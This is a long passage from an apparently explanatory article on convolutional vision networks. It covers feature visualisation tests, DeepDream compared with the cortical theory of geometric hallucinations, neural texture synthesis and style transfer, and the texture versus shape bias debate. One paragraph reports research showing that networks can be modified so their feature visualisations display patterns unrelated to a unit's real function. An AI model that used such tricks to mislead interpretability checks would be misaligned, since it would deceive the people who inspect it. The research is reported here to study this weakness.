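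The strokes in early-layer DeepDream pictures are harder to dismiss as artefacts because they follow edges in the photograph, which a pattern caused by the stride would not do, and their orientation selectivity matches that of the learned filters. However, their range of widths comes largely from the choice of four image sizes.

### Do synthesized images help people predict a unit?

If a visualization explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). They showed people images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. With images made by Olah and colleagues' method, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared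 with 50% for guessing. With photographs from the dataset, they were right 92% of the time and were also faster and more confident.

The new images were also photographs, which probably favoured the people who had studied photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used a harder test, which was whether visualizations reveal causes. They made two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked participants which square changed the unit's activation more.

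| What people studied beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Synthesized images | 68% |
| Other visualizations, including photographs | 66% to 67% |

Synthesised images helped people a little, but no more than photographs did. This contradicts the claim that optimisation helps people understand causes better, at least for units taken from across the network.

Newer networks are no easier to understand in this sense. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 human responses for nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made individual units more predictable, and InceptionV1 did at least as well as the more recent designs.

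Visualizations can also be made deceptive on purpose. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, gave a network a small circuit that distinguishes synthesized images from photographs. For photographs, the visualized unit behaved as before. While a visualization was being optimized, the circuit sent the unit a different signal, so the picture showed an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the unit's normal function. Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect by retraining the weights, without changing the network's architecture or greatly reducing its performance.

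Nobody has suggested that Google's InceptionV1 contains such a trick. But Geirhos and colleagues found that unmodified networks process synthesised images quite differently from photographs, which is more relevant to ordinary networks. They also proved that an optimised image reliably predicts a unit's behaviour on other inputs only for a very limited class of functions.

### Checking early layers against their weights

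The first layer comes close to that limited class. Before the rectifier, a conv2d0 unit is a weighted sum, and the sum for an image patch *x* is:

*w* · *x* = |*w*| × |*x*| × cos θ

Here |*w*| and |*x*| are the lengths of the filter and the patch, and θ is the angle between them. For a fixed |*x*|, which roughly means a fixed contrast, the sum is largest when θ is zero. The best patch is then the filter itself, so there is no need to search for it. If an optimised image of a conv2d0 unit shows vertical stripes, anyone can check for them in the filter by printing its 147 weights.

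An optimised image can also distort the filter's pattern. If the only limit is that pixels must stay between 0 and 255, the best patch is as bright as possible wherever the weight is positive and as dark as possible wherever it is negative. For a Gabor filter, this gives stripes with hard borders that do not fade towards the edge of the receptive field, even though the weights do.

The deceptions that work on later layers also fail on conv2d0. Wherever a conv2d0 unit is active, its gradient is the same filter for a photograph as for noise, so an attacker cannot steer the optimisation towards an unrelated picture without changing the filter.

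Deeper units are harder to interpret. The weights of a conv2d2 unit apply to mixtures of first-layer filters instead of pixels. Someone who knows what those filters detect can read the unit's 576 weights as an arrangement of edges and colours, and compare it with the optimised image. By mixed3b, the paths from pixels to a unit pass through several rectifiers and hundreds of other units, so interpreting the unit's weights requires a catalogue of the earlier units.

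## 2015 to 2024: DeepDream patterns compared with geometric hallucinations

Soon after Google released DeepDream, viewers compared its pictures with what people see after taking LSD or psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. Some took the likeness as a hint that image networks and the visual cortex work in similar ways. The abstract patterns of early layers are most naturally compared with the geometric hallucinations that many drug users report. A detailed theory explains how V1 could produce these hallucinations.

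### Klüver's form constants

Heinrich Klüver sorted reports of geometric hallucinations into four classes, which he called form constants:

- gratings, lattices, honeycombs, chequerboards and filigree
- cobwebs
- tunnels, funnels and cones
- spirals

Drugs, flickering light, some anaesthetics, pressure on the eyeballs, and waking up or falling asleep can all cause geometric hallucinations, according to Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2001) in *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex*. They quote an observer from 1913 who saw countless concentric rings of fine wire, which became a deep tunnel as the centre seemed to recede. Blind people also have such hallucinations, which suggests that the patterns originate in the brain.

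Flicker is convenient for experiments because it needs no drug. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* analyses written accounts of the Dreamachine, which uses stroboscopic light, and finds many reports of geometric forms and vivid colours. *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population* used flicker to produce a simpler hallucination of grey blobs moving around a ring. The results suggested that the hallucination involves parts of the visual cortex laid out as a map of the visual field, such as V1.

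### How an even sheet of cells produces stripes

In 1979 Bard Ermentrout and Jack Cowan modelled V1 as a flat sheet of excitatory and inhibitory cells. In a simplified version, each cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits cells further away. If a narrow band of cells becomes slightly more active by chance, it excites its immediate surroundings and suppresses a strip on either side. Cells beyond those strips then receive less inhibition, so they become more active and start the next stripe.

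Whether the stripes grow or fade depends on their spatial frequency *f*:

growth rate = μ*W*(*f*) − α

Here α is the rate at which activity decays by itself, μ is the strength with which cells drive one another, and *W*(*f*) is the gain of the connections at that frequency. For example, let excitation and inhibition both fall off as bell curves of equal total strength, with inhibition reaching twice as far. If the width of the excitatory curve is the unit of distance, then *W* = exp(−*q*²/2) − exp(−2*q*²), where *q* is 2π divided by the width of one cycle. With α = 1:

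| Width of one cycle | *W* | Growth rate, μ = 2 | Growth rate, μ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| 6.5 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

At μ = 2, every pattern fades and the sheet stays evenly active. At μ = 2.3, stripes about 6.5 units wide start to grow, while much broader or finer ones still fade. Growth stops when the cells approach their maximum firing rate. In the theory, a hallucinogen or a flickering light is assumed to push V1 across the threshold between these two values of μ.

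The formula gives stripes at every angle the same growth rate, so several sets can grow together. Two sets at right angles make a chequerboard, and three sets 60 degrees apart make a hexagonal pattern.

### How the cortical map turns stripes into tunnels and spirals

V1 has about the same density of cells throughout, but retinal ganglion cells thin out away from the centre of gaze. At a distance *r* from the centre, their density is roughly proportional to 1/*r*². A small patch of the visual field at distance *r* and angle θ has an area of *r* d*r* dθ, so the number of ganglion cells in it is proportional to:

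(1/*r*²) × *r* d*r* dθ = (d*r*/*r*) dθ = d(ln *r*) dθ

A map with the coordinates *x* = ln *r* and *y* = θ therefore gives every ganglion cell the same area of cortex. *Reproducing sensory induced hallucinations via neural fields* (2022) uses the same map. The map fails near the centre of gaze, where the mapping in V1 is closer to an ordinary enlargement.

A straight stripe of activity in V1 can now take three forms in the visual field:

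- A vertical stripe has a constant *x*, so *r* is constant too and the person sees a ring.
- A horizontal stripe has a constant *y*, so θ is constant and the person sees a ray from the centre.
- An oblique stripe follows *y* = *ax*, so θ = *a* ln *r*, or *r* = exp(θ/*a*). This is a logarithmic spiral.

Evenly spaced vertical stripes at *x* = 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 become rings with radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Because the rings crowd together towards the centre, they look like the inside of a tunnel. For an oblique stripe with *a* = 9.06, one turn of the spiral looks like this:

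| Angle θ | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 360° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* (θ in radians) | 0 | 1.57 | 3.14 | 4.71 | 6.28 |
| *x* = *y*/9.06 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Distance *r* | 1 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.68 | 2 |

A straight line in the cortex, along which *x* and *y* increase in fixed proportion, can correspond to a spiral in the visual field whose distance from the centre doubles with every turn.

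Each hemisphere of the brain contains only half of this map, so a person needs matching stripes in both halves to see a complete ring. Observers do report patterns that continue across the midline. Bressloff and colleagues noted that nerve fibres between the hemispheres might keep the halves aligned, but left the question for later work.

### Cobwebs and honeycombs

In Ermentrout and Cowan's model, V1 cells signal position but have no preferred orientation. Bressloff and colleagues described this as treating V1 "as if it were just a cortical retina". The model therefore cannot produce cobwebs, honeycombs or latticed tunnels, which consist of short lines rather than light and dark areas.

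Bressloff and colleagues added orientation, along with two types of connection known from anatomy. A cell connects to most of its neighbours within about half a millimetre. Longer fibres connect it to cells with a similar preferred orientation, making contact only every half millimetre or so, and tend to run in the direction of that orientation. So a cell that prefers horizontal edges connects to other horizontal-edge cells further along the same horizontal line. With these connections, the model produced examples of all four form constants.

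Explaining all four with one wiring scheme is a considerable success, although the patterns were known in advance and the results depend on the exact form of the long connections. The evidence from brain recordings is less clear. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, a review, reports that some studies found weaker activity in V1 than in later areas, but it still describes the evidence as consistent with hallucinations that start in V1 and spread.

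### The two mechanisms compared

DeepDream and the cortical model both amplify the patterns a system is tuned to. In the cortical model, as in the simplified linear layer discussed earlier, the frequency with the highest gain dominates. But the cortex has a threshold below which all patterns fade, while the linear layer has no decay term, so every grating with a gain above zero grows from the first step.

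InceptionV1 also lacks the two features the cortical theory depends on. Units in the same layer do not connect to one another, and the network processes the image on a regular grid, so a straight stripe of activations corresponds to a straight stripe in the picture. DeepDream can still produce gratings and lattices for reasons similar to those in the cortical theory, but it has no equivalent of the map that creates tunnels and spirals. A DeepDream picture can have a centre if the user repeatedly zooms in, but the zoom is not part of the network.

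The optimizer does supply a temporary substitute for connections between units, because adding one unit's filter to the image also changes the input of overlapping units. In a linear layer, the effect on a second unit is proportional to the dot product of the two filters over their shared pixels. For the 3 by 3 vertical edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1:

| Position of the second unit | Effect |
|---|---|
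| Same position | 6 |
| One row up or down | 4 |
| Two rows up or down | 2 |
| One column to the side | 0 |
| Two columns to the side | −3 |

An active edge unit thus strengthens units further along the edge and weakens units two columns to the side. The long connections in Bressloff and colleagues' cortical model also link cells along a line, which may be why both systems produce continuous contours. But in DeepDream, units affect each other directly only where their receptive fields overlap, and only while the optimizer is changing pixels. When InceptionV1 classifies a photograph, it computes each activation once, so no pattern can grow. The cortical patterns can form without a photograph or an outside program.

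*Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* describes a network that is closer to the cortex in this respect. During training, it alternates between processing images of handwritten digits and generating its own activity. When the researchers shifted it towards the generating mode, its internal activity added, without an optimizer, smooth strokes that were not in the original digit. But those strokes reflect the training images, whereas in the cortical theory the patterns come from the wiring of V1. A common wiring plan would explain why people report the same few forms whether the cause is a drug or a flickering light.

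### The Hallucination Machine

In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2017), Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues tested how DeepDream images affect people. They filmed the University of Sussex campus with a panoramic camera, applied DeepDream to every frame and showed the result in a virtual-reality headset. They called the system the Hallucination Machine.

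Twelve people watched the altered and original videos, each for two three-minute periods, and rated their experience on 17 questions. Ten ratings differed between the videos, including those for patterns, strangeness and vividness. Seven of these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of questions.

Suzuki and colleagues then compared the ratings with those of 15 volunteers who had received psilocybin in an earlier study. The video was rated as less intense than the drug, which was the only clear difference in 14 comparisons. The researchers described the experiences as broadly similar, but with only 12 people in the video group and 15 in the psilocybin group, the data on the other 13 questions were too weak to show whether the experiences differed.

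In a second experiment, 22 other people held down a button for what they judged to be one, two or four seconds while watching. Psychedelic drugs often distort the sense of time, but the DeepDream video had no measurable effect on it. *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* gave 52 people a similar questionnaire and again found higher ratings after DeepDream videos than after the originals.

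The video tested in the 2017 study came from inception_4d/pool, a later layer with receptive fields up to 331 pixels wide. Suzuki and colleagues also made images from two earlier layers, conv2/3x3 (called conv2d2 here) and inception_3b/output (mixed3b). They suggested that geometric hallucinations could result from too much influence from early visual areas, and hallucinations of objects from too much influence from later ones. But they used the early-layer images only as illustrations, so neither experiment tested this idea.

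### Matching images to remembered hallucinations

Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman later tested abstract patterns in *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks* (2024), using CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. They amplified its fourth convolutional layer, conv4, to imitate simple hallucinations such as geometric patterns, and its final layer to imitate hallucinations of objects. They made some images by changing pixels directly, as DeepDream does, and others with a second network that kept the results close to realistic photographs.

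In an online survey, people who had taken a psychedelic within the past year chose one of these experiences to recall. Each trial showed them three images of each type, and they picked the one closest to what they remembered or skipped the trial. Suzuki and colleagues had planned for 200 participants but could analyse only 77, so they treated the results as exploratory.

Participants chose the directly altered images far more often, for both simple and complex hallucinations. Among the simple patterns, they preferred images after 10 rounds of amplification to those after 100 or 1,000, which suggests that their simple hallucinations were mild distortions rather than elaborate kaleidoscopic patterns. People who remembered a stronger experience tended to choose more heavily altered images, with a modest correlation of 0.31. Participants also rated their simple hallucinations as more dependent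 on the visible scene than independent of it, averaging 2.3 on a scale from 1 (completely dependent) to 5 (completely independent). DeepDream's strokes similarly depend on the photograph.

The researchers also interviewed 22 patients whose hallucinations resulted from Parkinson's disease, Lewy body dementia or loss of sight. All the patients who could complete the image task chose pictures made with the second network. Five of them had simple hallucinations, and they too preferred this network's versions of conv4 patterns. So the researchers could use the same layer to imitate two quite different kinds of simple hallucination by changing how they generated the image.

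This makes conv4 hard to interpret as a stand-in for V1. It is also not an early layer, since its receptive fields are 131 pixels wide, larger than any in mixed3b. In Zeiler and Fergus's similar network, the fourth layer already responded to dog faces. The survey also included no patterns calculated from the theory of V1, which would have been the most informative alternative. Its results show that people remember psychedelic images as less photographic than the second network's pictures, but not which part of the brain is responsible.

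In *Beyond the reducing valve* (Suzuki, 2026), the lead researcher of both studies distinguishes between a structural analogy, a useful metaphor and a testable hypothesis about networks and brains. He accepts that the basic form constants follow mathematically from V1's architecture, but explains DeepDream's patterns as exposed features that the network learned for classification. For early layers, the resemblance between the two kinds of pattern supports the modest claim that amplifying edge detectors can fill a picture with lines and lattices. It is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the cortical theory explains similar patterns by connections that InceptionV1 lacks.

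## 2015 onwards: how early layers represent texture

DeepDream applied to early layers fills surfaces with small repeating ornament as well as lines, which suggests that these layers carry information about texture. It is a poor test of this because it does not try to reproduce a particular texture. A better test is to take a photograph of a texture such as gravel, compute statistics of a layer's activations, and search for a new image with the same statistics. If people take the new image for gravel, the statistics capture the information needed to reproduce how gravel looks.

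In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) trace this approach to Béla Julesz, who conjectured that joint histograms of pixels define a texture. A joint histogram counts how often each combination of *N* pixel values occurs in a given arrangement. Pairs of pixels are not enough, as Olshausen and Field's squiggly lines showed. Larger groups soon become unmanageable, since nine pixels with 256 grey levels each already have about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations.

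Later models therefore used statistics of filter outputs instead of pixels. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, filtered each texture with pairs of striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart, like those in the energy model. The magnitude of each pair's output is the square root of that model's response, so it hardly depends on phase. An earlier version, *Texture Modeling and Synthesis using Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (1999), lists the statistics, which include correlations between magnitudes at different orientations and scales. A sharp edge raises the magnitudes of coarse and fine filters in the same place, so these correlations preserve some of the information that pixel pairs lose. To synthesise a texture, Portilla and Simoncelli started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted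 it to match each statistic in turn. Physiologists later used such textures to compare V1 with V2.

### The Gram matrix

Portilla and Simoncelli chose both the filters and the statistics by hand. Gatys and colleagues took their filters from VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, whose 16 convolutional layers all have 3 by 3 filters. They used only one kind of statistic, the Gram matrix of a layer:

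*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ × *F*ⱼₖ

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the activation of unit *i* at position *k*, and the sum covers all positions. An entry is large if units *i* and *j* are often strongly active in the same place. *High-Resolution Multi-Scale Neural Texture Synthesis* (2017) gives the example of how often a "stripy" feature occurs together with a "green" one. With those two units and four positions:

| Arrangement | Stripes unit | Green unit | Stripes × stripes | Stripes × green | Green × green |
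|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Positions reversed | 0, 2, 0, 3 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Only green moved | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The shared entry in the first row is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 7. Reversing or otherwise shuffling the positions leaves it at 7, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum. In the third row, each unit is as active as before, but the stripes are no longer green, so the shared entry drops to 0. The matrix therefore discards layout but records which features occur together.

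To make a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from noise and changed the pixels step by step to reduce this error:

*E* = 1/(4*N*²*M*²) × Σ (*G*ᵢⱼ − *Ĝ*ᵢⱼ)²

*N* is the number of units, *M* is the number of positions, and *Ĝ* is the Gram matrix of the new image. For the third row of the table, *E* is (7² + 7²)/(4 × 2² × 4²), or 0.38. The 7² appears twice because the shared entry occurs twice in the full matrix. With several layers, the total error is the sum of the layers' errors.

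DeepDream maximizes half the sum of a layer's squared activations, which equals half the sum of the diagonal entries *G*ᵢᵢ of the same matrix, so its score also does not depend on layout. DeepDream increases this sum without a target, while texture synthesis matches every entry of the matrix to that of a real picture.

### From noise to gravel, layer by layer

When Gatys and colleagues matched only VGG-19's first layer, the result had little structure and looked much like noise with the same power spectrum. Algebra explains most of this. Without a rectifier, the activation of unit *i* is the dot product of its filter *w*ᵢ and the patch *x*ₖ, so:

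*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (*w*ᵢ · *x*ₖ)(*w*ⱼ · *x*ₖ) = *w*ᵢᵀ (Σₖ *x*ₖ*x*ₖᵀ) *w*ⱼ

The Gram matrix of a purely linear layer depends only on statistics of pairs of pixels, however good the filters are, and these statistics do not capture edges. The rectifier removes this limit, but VGG-19's first filters are only 3 pixels wide, so they can capture very little structure.

As Gatys and colleagues matched more layers, the textures reproduced larger structures. The receptive fields of VGG-19's first four pooling layers are 6, 16, 52 and 124 pixels wide. When they matched layers up to the fourth pooling layer, they considered the resulting natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and adding higher layers did not improve them. When the source was a photograph of an object instead of a texture, the result preserved pieces of the photograph but not their arrangement, and matching more layers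 made the pieces larger.

The synthesised images do retain some information about position. One source picture had a yellow box near its lower left corner, and the box reappeared near that corner in the synthesised versions. Gatys and colleagues found that some units from conv3_1 onwards are strongly active only along the image border, perhaps because the network pads the image with zeros before filtering it.

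Gatys and colleagues reduced the full set of statistics from about 852,000 numbers to about 10,000 with little loss of quality. This suggests that the method doesn't simply copy its source, which was a possibility with the full set because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has only about 197,000 values.

Researchers still use the method to synthesise test images, as in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) and *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026).

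### Style transfer and brushstrokes

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, used the same statistics to repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. Starting from noise, they searched for an image that minimises:

total error = α × content error + β × style error

The content error compares the new image with the photograph in one layer, conv4_2, position by position. The style error compares the Gram matrices of the new image and the painting in five layers, from conv1_1 to conv5_1. The content error therefore keeps objects where they are, while the style error changes how their surfaces look. In one example, a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen took on the colours and strokes of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, with the houses still in place.

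These statistics capture brushstrokes well. A stroke a few pixels wide fits inside an early receptive field and, because it has a direction, strongly activates units for that orientation and colour. A painting can contain thousands of similar strokes that add to the same few entries of the matrix, and moving one of them leaves the entries almost unchanged. A curved stroke activates units for neighbouring orientations at the same position, so the entries those units share also reflect how strokes bend. Composition, such as where the moon is, has hardly any effect on early-layer sums.

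If this account is right, the method should work less well for styles that depend on something other than repeated marks. *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) reports that the original algorithm generally gave great results for repetitive styles, but often failed to meet people's expectations with others.

Later layers also contribute to style. Gatys and colleagues usually got their most appealing pictures by matching style in layers up to conv5_1, where receptive fields are 156 pixels wide. When they used only the lower layers, the picture had the painting's colours and small marks but was less smooth and continuous. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) describes the method more simply, as taking style from correlations in low layers and content from activations in higher ones.

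Gatys and colleagues also compared their statistics with complex cells in V1, which they described as extracting correlations between neurons. The comparison works best for the diagonal entries of the Gram matrix, which sum squared outputs as the energy model does. However, the energy model combines two filters at one place, whereas the Gram matrix sums over the whole image. Most of the matrix's entries also multiply the outputs of two different units.

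### Random filters

Gatys and colleagues also tried to synthesize textures using VGG-19 with random weights. This failed, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial. Two papers in 2016 contradicted that conclusion.

*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) generated textures with a single convolutional layer and a rectifier. It compared random filters, 11 pixels wide, with sine waves and with filters derived from photographs by PCA or by grouping similar patches. The random filters did as well as or better than those from photographs. A version with 1,024 random filters between 3 and 55 pixels wide often rivalled VGG-19, and was particularly good at regular patterns such as brick walls, on which Gatys and colleagues had reported failures.

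He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016), in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, got VGG-19 itself to work with random weights, for both textures and style transfer. They rescaled each layer's error so that all layers influenced the image similarly, and suggested that poor scaling had caused the failure in 2015. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues instead suspected that the earlier search had stopped too soon. He and colleagues found that trained weights were slightly better for neatly arranged textures. They also selected their random weights, drawing several sets for each layer and keeping the one that best allowed them to reconstruct a reference photograph.

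*What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2017) concluded that depth, pooling and training are all unnecessary. But random filters may succeed partly by copying the original image. The Gram matrix of 1,024 units has 524,800 distinct entries, over twice as many as the colour values in a 256 by 256 picture, which leaves little freedom to produce something new. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues reported in 2016 that their textures varied less than those from VGG-19, and that deeper random networks had occasionally reproduced the original exactly.

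Even so, these results indicate that texture synthesis works mostly because of the network's architecture rather than its training. Small filters applied everywhere, a rectifier and a sum over positions are enough to produce good textures. The source photograph supplies the pattern and the filters only have to measure it, which random filters can do if there are enough of them. DeepDream has no target texture, so its strokes depend on learned filters that favour some patterns over others. Classification also needs learned filters, as Yosinski and colleagues found when they froze layers of random ones.

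### A cat with elephant skin

If layers represent texture this well, a network might classify photographs by texture rather than by object shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and made 1,280 pictures from 16 categories. Four networks had classified all the source images correctly.

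People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The measure, called shape bias, is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
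| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. In a later test of ResNet-50 on pictures from the same set, 11.7% of answers matched the shape, 48.4% matched the texture, and about 40% matched neither.

Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture can therefore classify by shape, but ordinary ImageNet training does not require it to.

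BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 with small receptive fields, so they have to classify images from local detail. A BagNet with fields of at most 9 by 9 pixels, barely larger than those of conv2d0, included the right ImageNet category among its five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. After training on the repainted photographs, the same BagNet scored 10.0% on them, while the full network scored 79.0%.

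### How training photographs affect the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in more ordinary training choices. They first tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn, using large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution alone does not explain the bias.

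One cause is random cropping. To get more variety from the same photographs, engineers usually train on random pieces of them, sometimes as small as 8% of the picture. Such a piece may contain plenty of fur but only a little of the dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They also altered colours, blurred pictures and added noise. In the table, each row adds a change to the ones above it:

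| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Architecture had less effect. Replacing convolution in ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. The loss of accuracy in the table suggests that networks rely on texture because it helps them classify ImageNet images. For example, ImageNet has many breeds of dog with similar outlines, and fur helps to tell them apart.

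*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) continues this line of work by modelling the training input on how human vision develops.

### Removing one cue at a time

The pictures in the conflict test do not cleanly separate shape from texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline from the texture image. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the picture. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

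Other researchers found similar problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which contours from the texture image are still visible. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background substantially raised shape-bias scores across 86 networks. The networks had not changed, so the original scores partly reflected how much of the picture the texture covered.

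Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and 20 people chose from written names instead of icons. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up parts of objects. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to grey. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures:

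| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Weaker texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces their reliance on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the improvement between them is strong evidence for the second claim.

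The first claim is weaker because the manipulations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of a picture's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges that early layers would respond to. A fairer comparison would remove equal shares of each cue, but this is difficult because the two overlap. For example, a tuft of fur 37 pixels wide contains both local shapes and texture.

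The two experiments also measure different things, because a network can favour texture when it conflicts with shape and still be accurate when texture is weak. For example, a network that can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur would lose little accuracy if the fur were smoothed, but it could still classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant.

The balance also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, weakening the texture substantially reduced its performance, probably because categories such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeated patterns. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour.

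### What a layer contains and what the network uses

Hermann and colleagues tested what individual layers represent, which neither experiment did. They froze trained networks and trained a simple classifier on the activations of one layer to name either the shape or the texture in the conflict pictures. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The classifier trained on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Yet AlexNet's own answers matched the shape in only 19.3% of cases and the texture in 32.1%.

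Part of this gap arises because the added classifier was trained on conflict pictures and AlexNet was not. But the accuracy for shape also fell from layer to layer in the final part of AlexNet, which turns features into categories. These final layers therefore discarded some of the network's information about shape, so its texture bias is a poor guide to what its convolutional layers contain.

The Gram matrix of a late layer can contain information about shape as well as texture. Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The classifier's top five guesses included the correct ImageNet category 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the whole network. Geirhos and colleagues cite this as evidence that texture is enough to recognise objects. But the receptive fields in that layer are 268 pixels wide, larger than the 224-pixel picture,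 so a single activation can depend on the shape of a whole object. The Gram matrix sums over positions, but this does not remove shape information contained in individual activations.

Receptive fields in early layers are too small for whole objects, and the same units respond to both shape and texture. An edge unit in conv2d0, with a field 7 pixels wide, can respond to the outline of a cat and to a wrinkle in an elephant's skin, and its activation does not distinguish the two.

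## 2020: sorting the first 1,056 units of one network into families

A later unit can separate the cat's outline from the elephant's wrinkle by combining several earlier ones, for example by responding only when the surfaces on the two sides of a line differ. Chris Olah, who had helped write the 2015 DeepDream post, and colleagues at OpenAI found such units in InceptionV1 while sorting all 1,056 units in its first five layers. They began the catalogue, published in 2020, because Olah wanted to spend at least a little time on every unit in the network.

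For each unit, the team looked at a synthesized image, the photographs that activated the unit most, and the weights linking it to neighbouring layers. Each kind of evidence can correct the others, for example when the photographs show a second pattern that is missing from the synthesized image.

In the mixed layers, a reduction filter often sits between two units, so no single weight links them. The team instead multiplied the weights along the path. If a mixed3a unit enters a reduction filter with a weight of 0.5, and the filter's output enters a mixed3b unit with a weight of 4, the combined weight is 2. When several reduction filters link the same two units, the team added the results for each path. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, acknowledge that this method ignores the rectifier between the two steps.

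The team defines a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as a line at different angles. They suspected that some families were "real", but said that they had grouped many others for convenience or had little confidence in them. They wrote whole articles about some units and spent a few minutes on others. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

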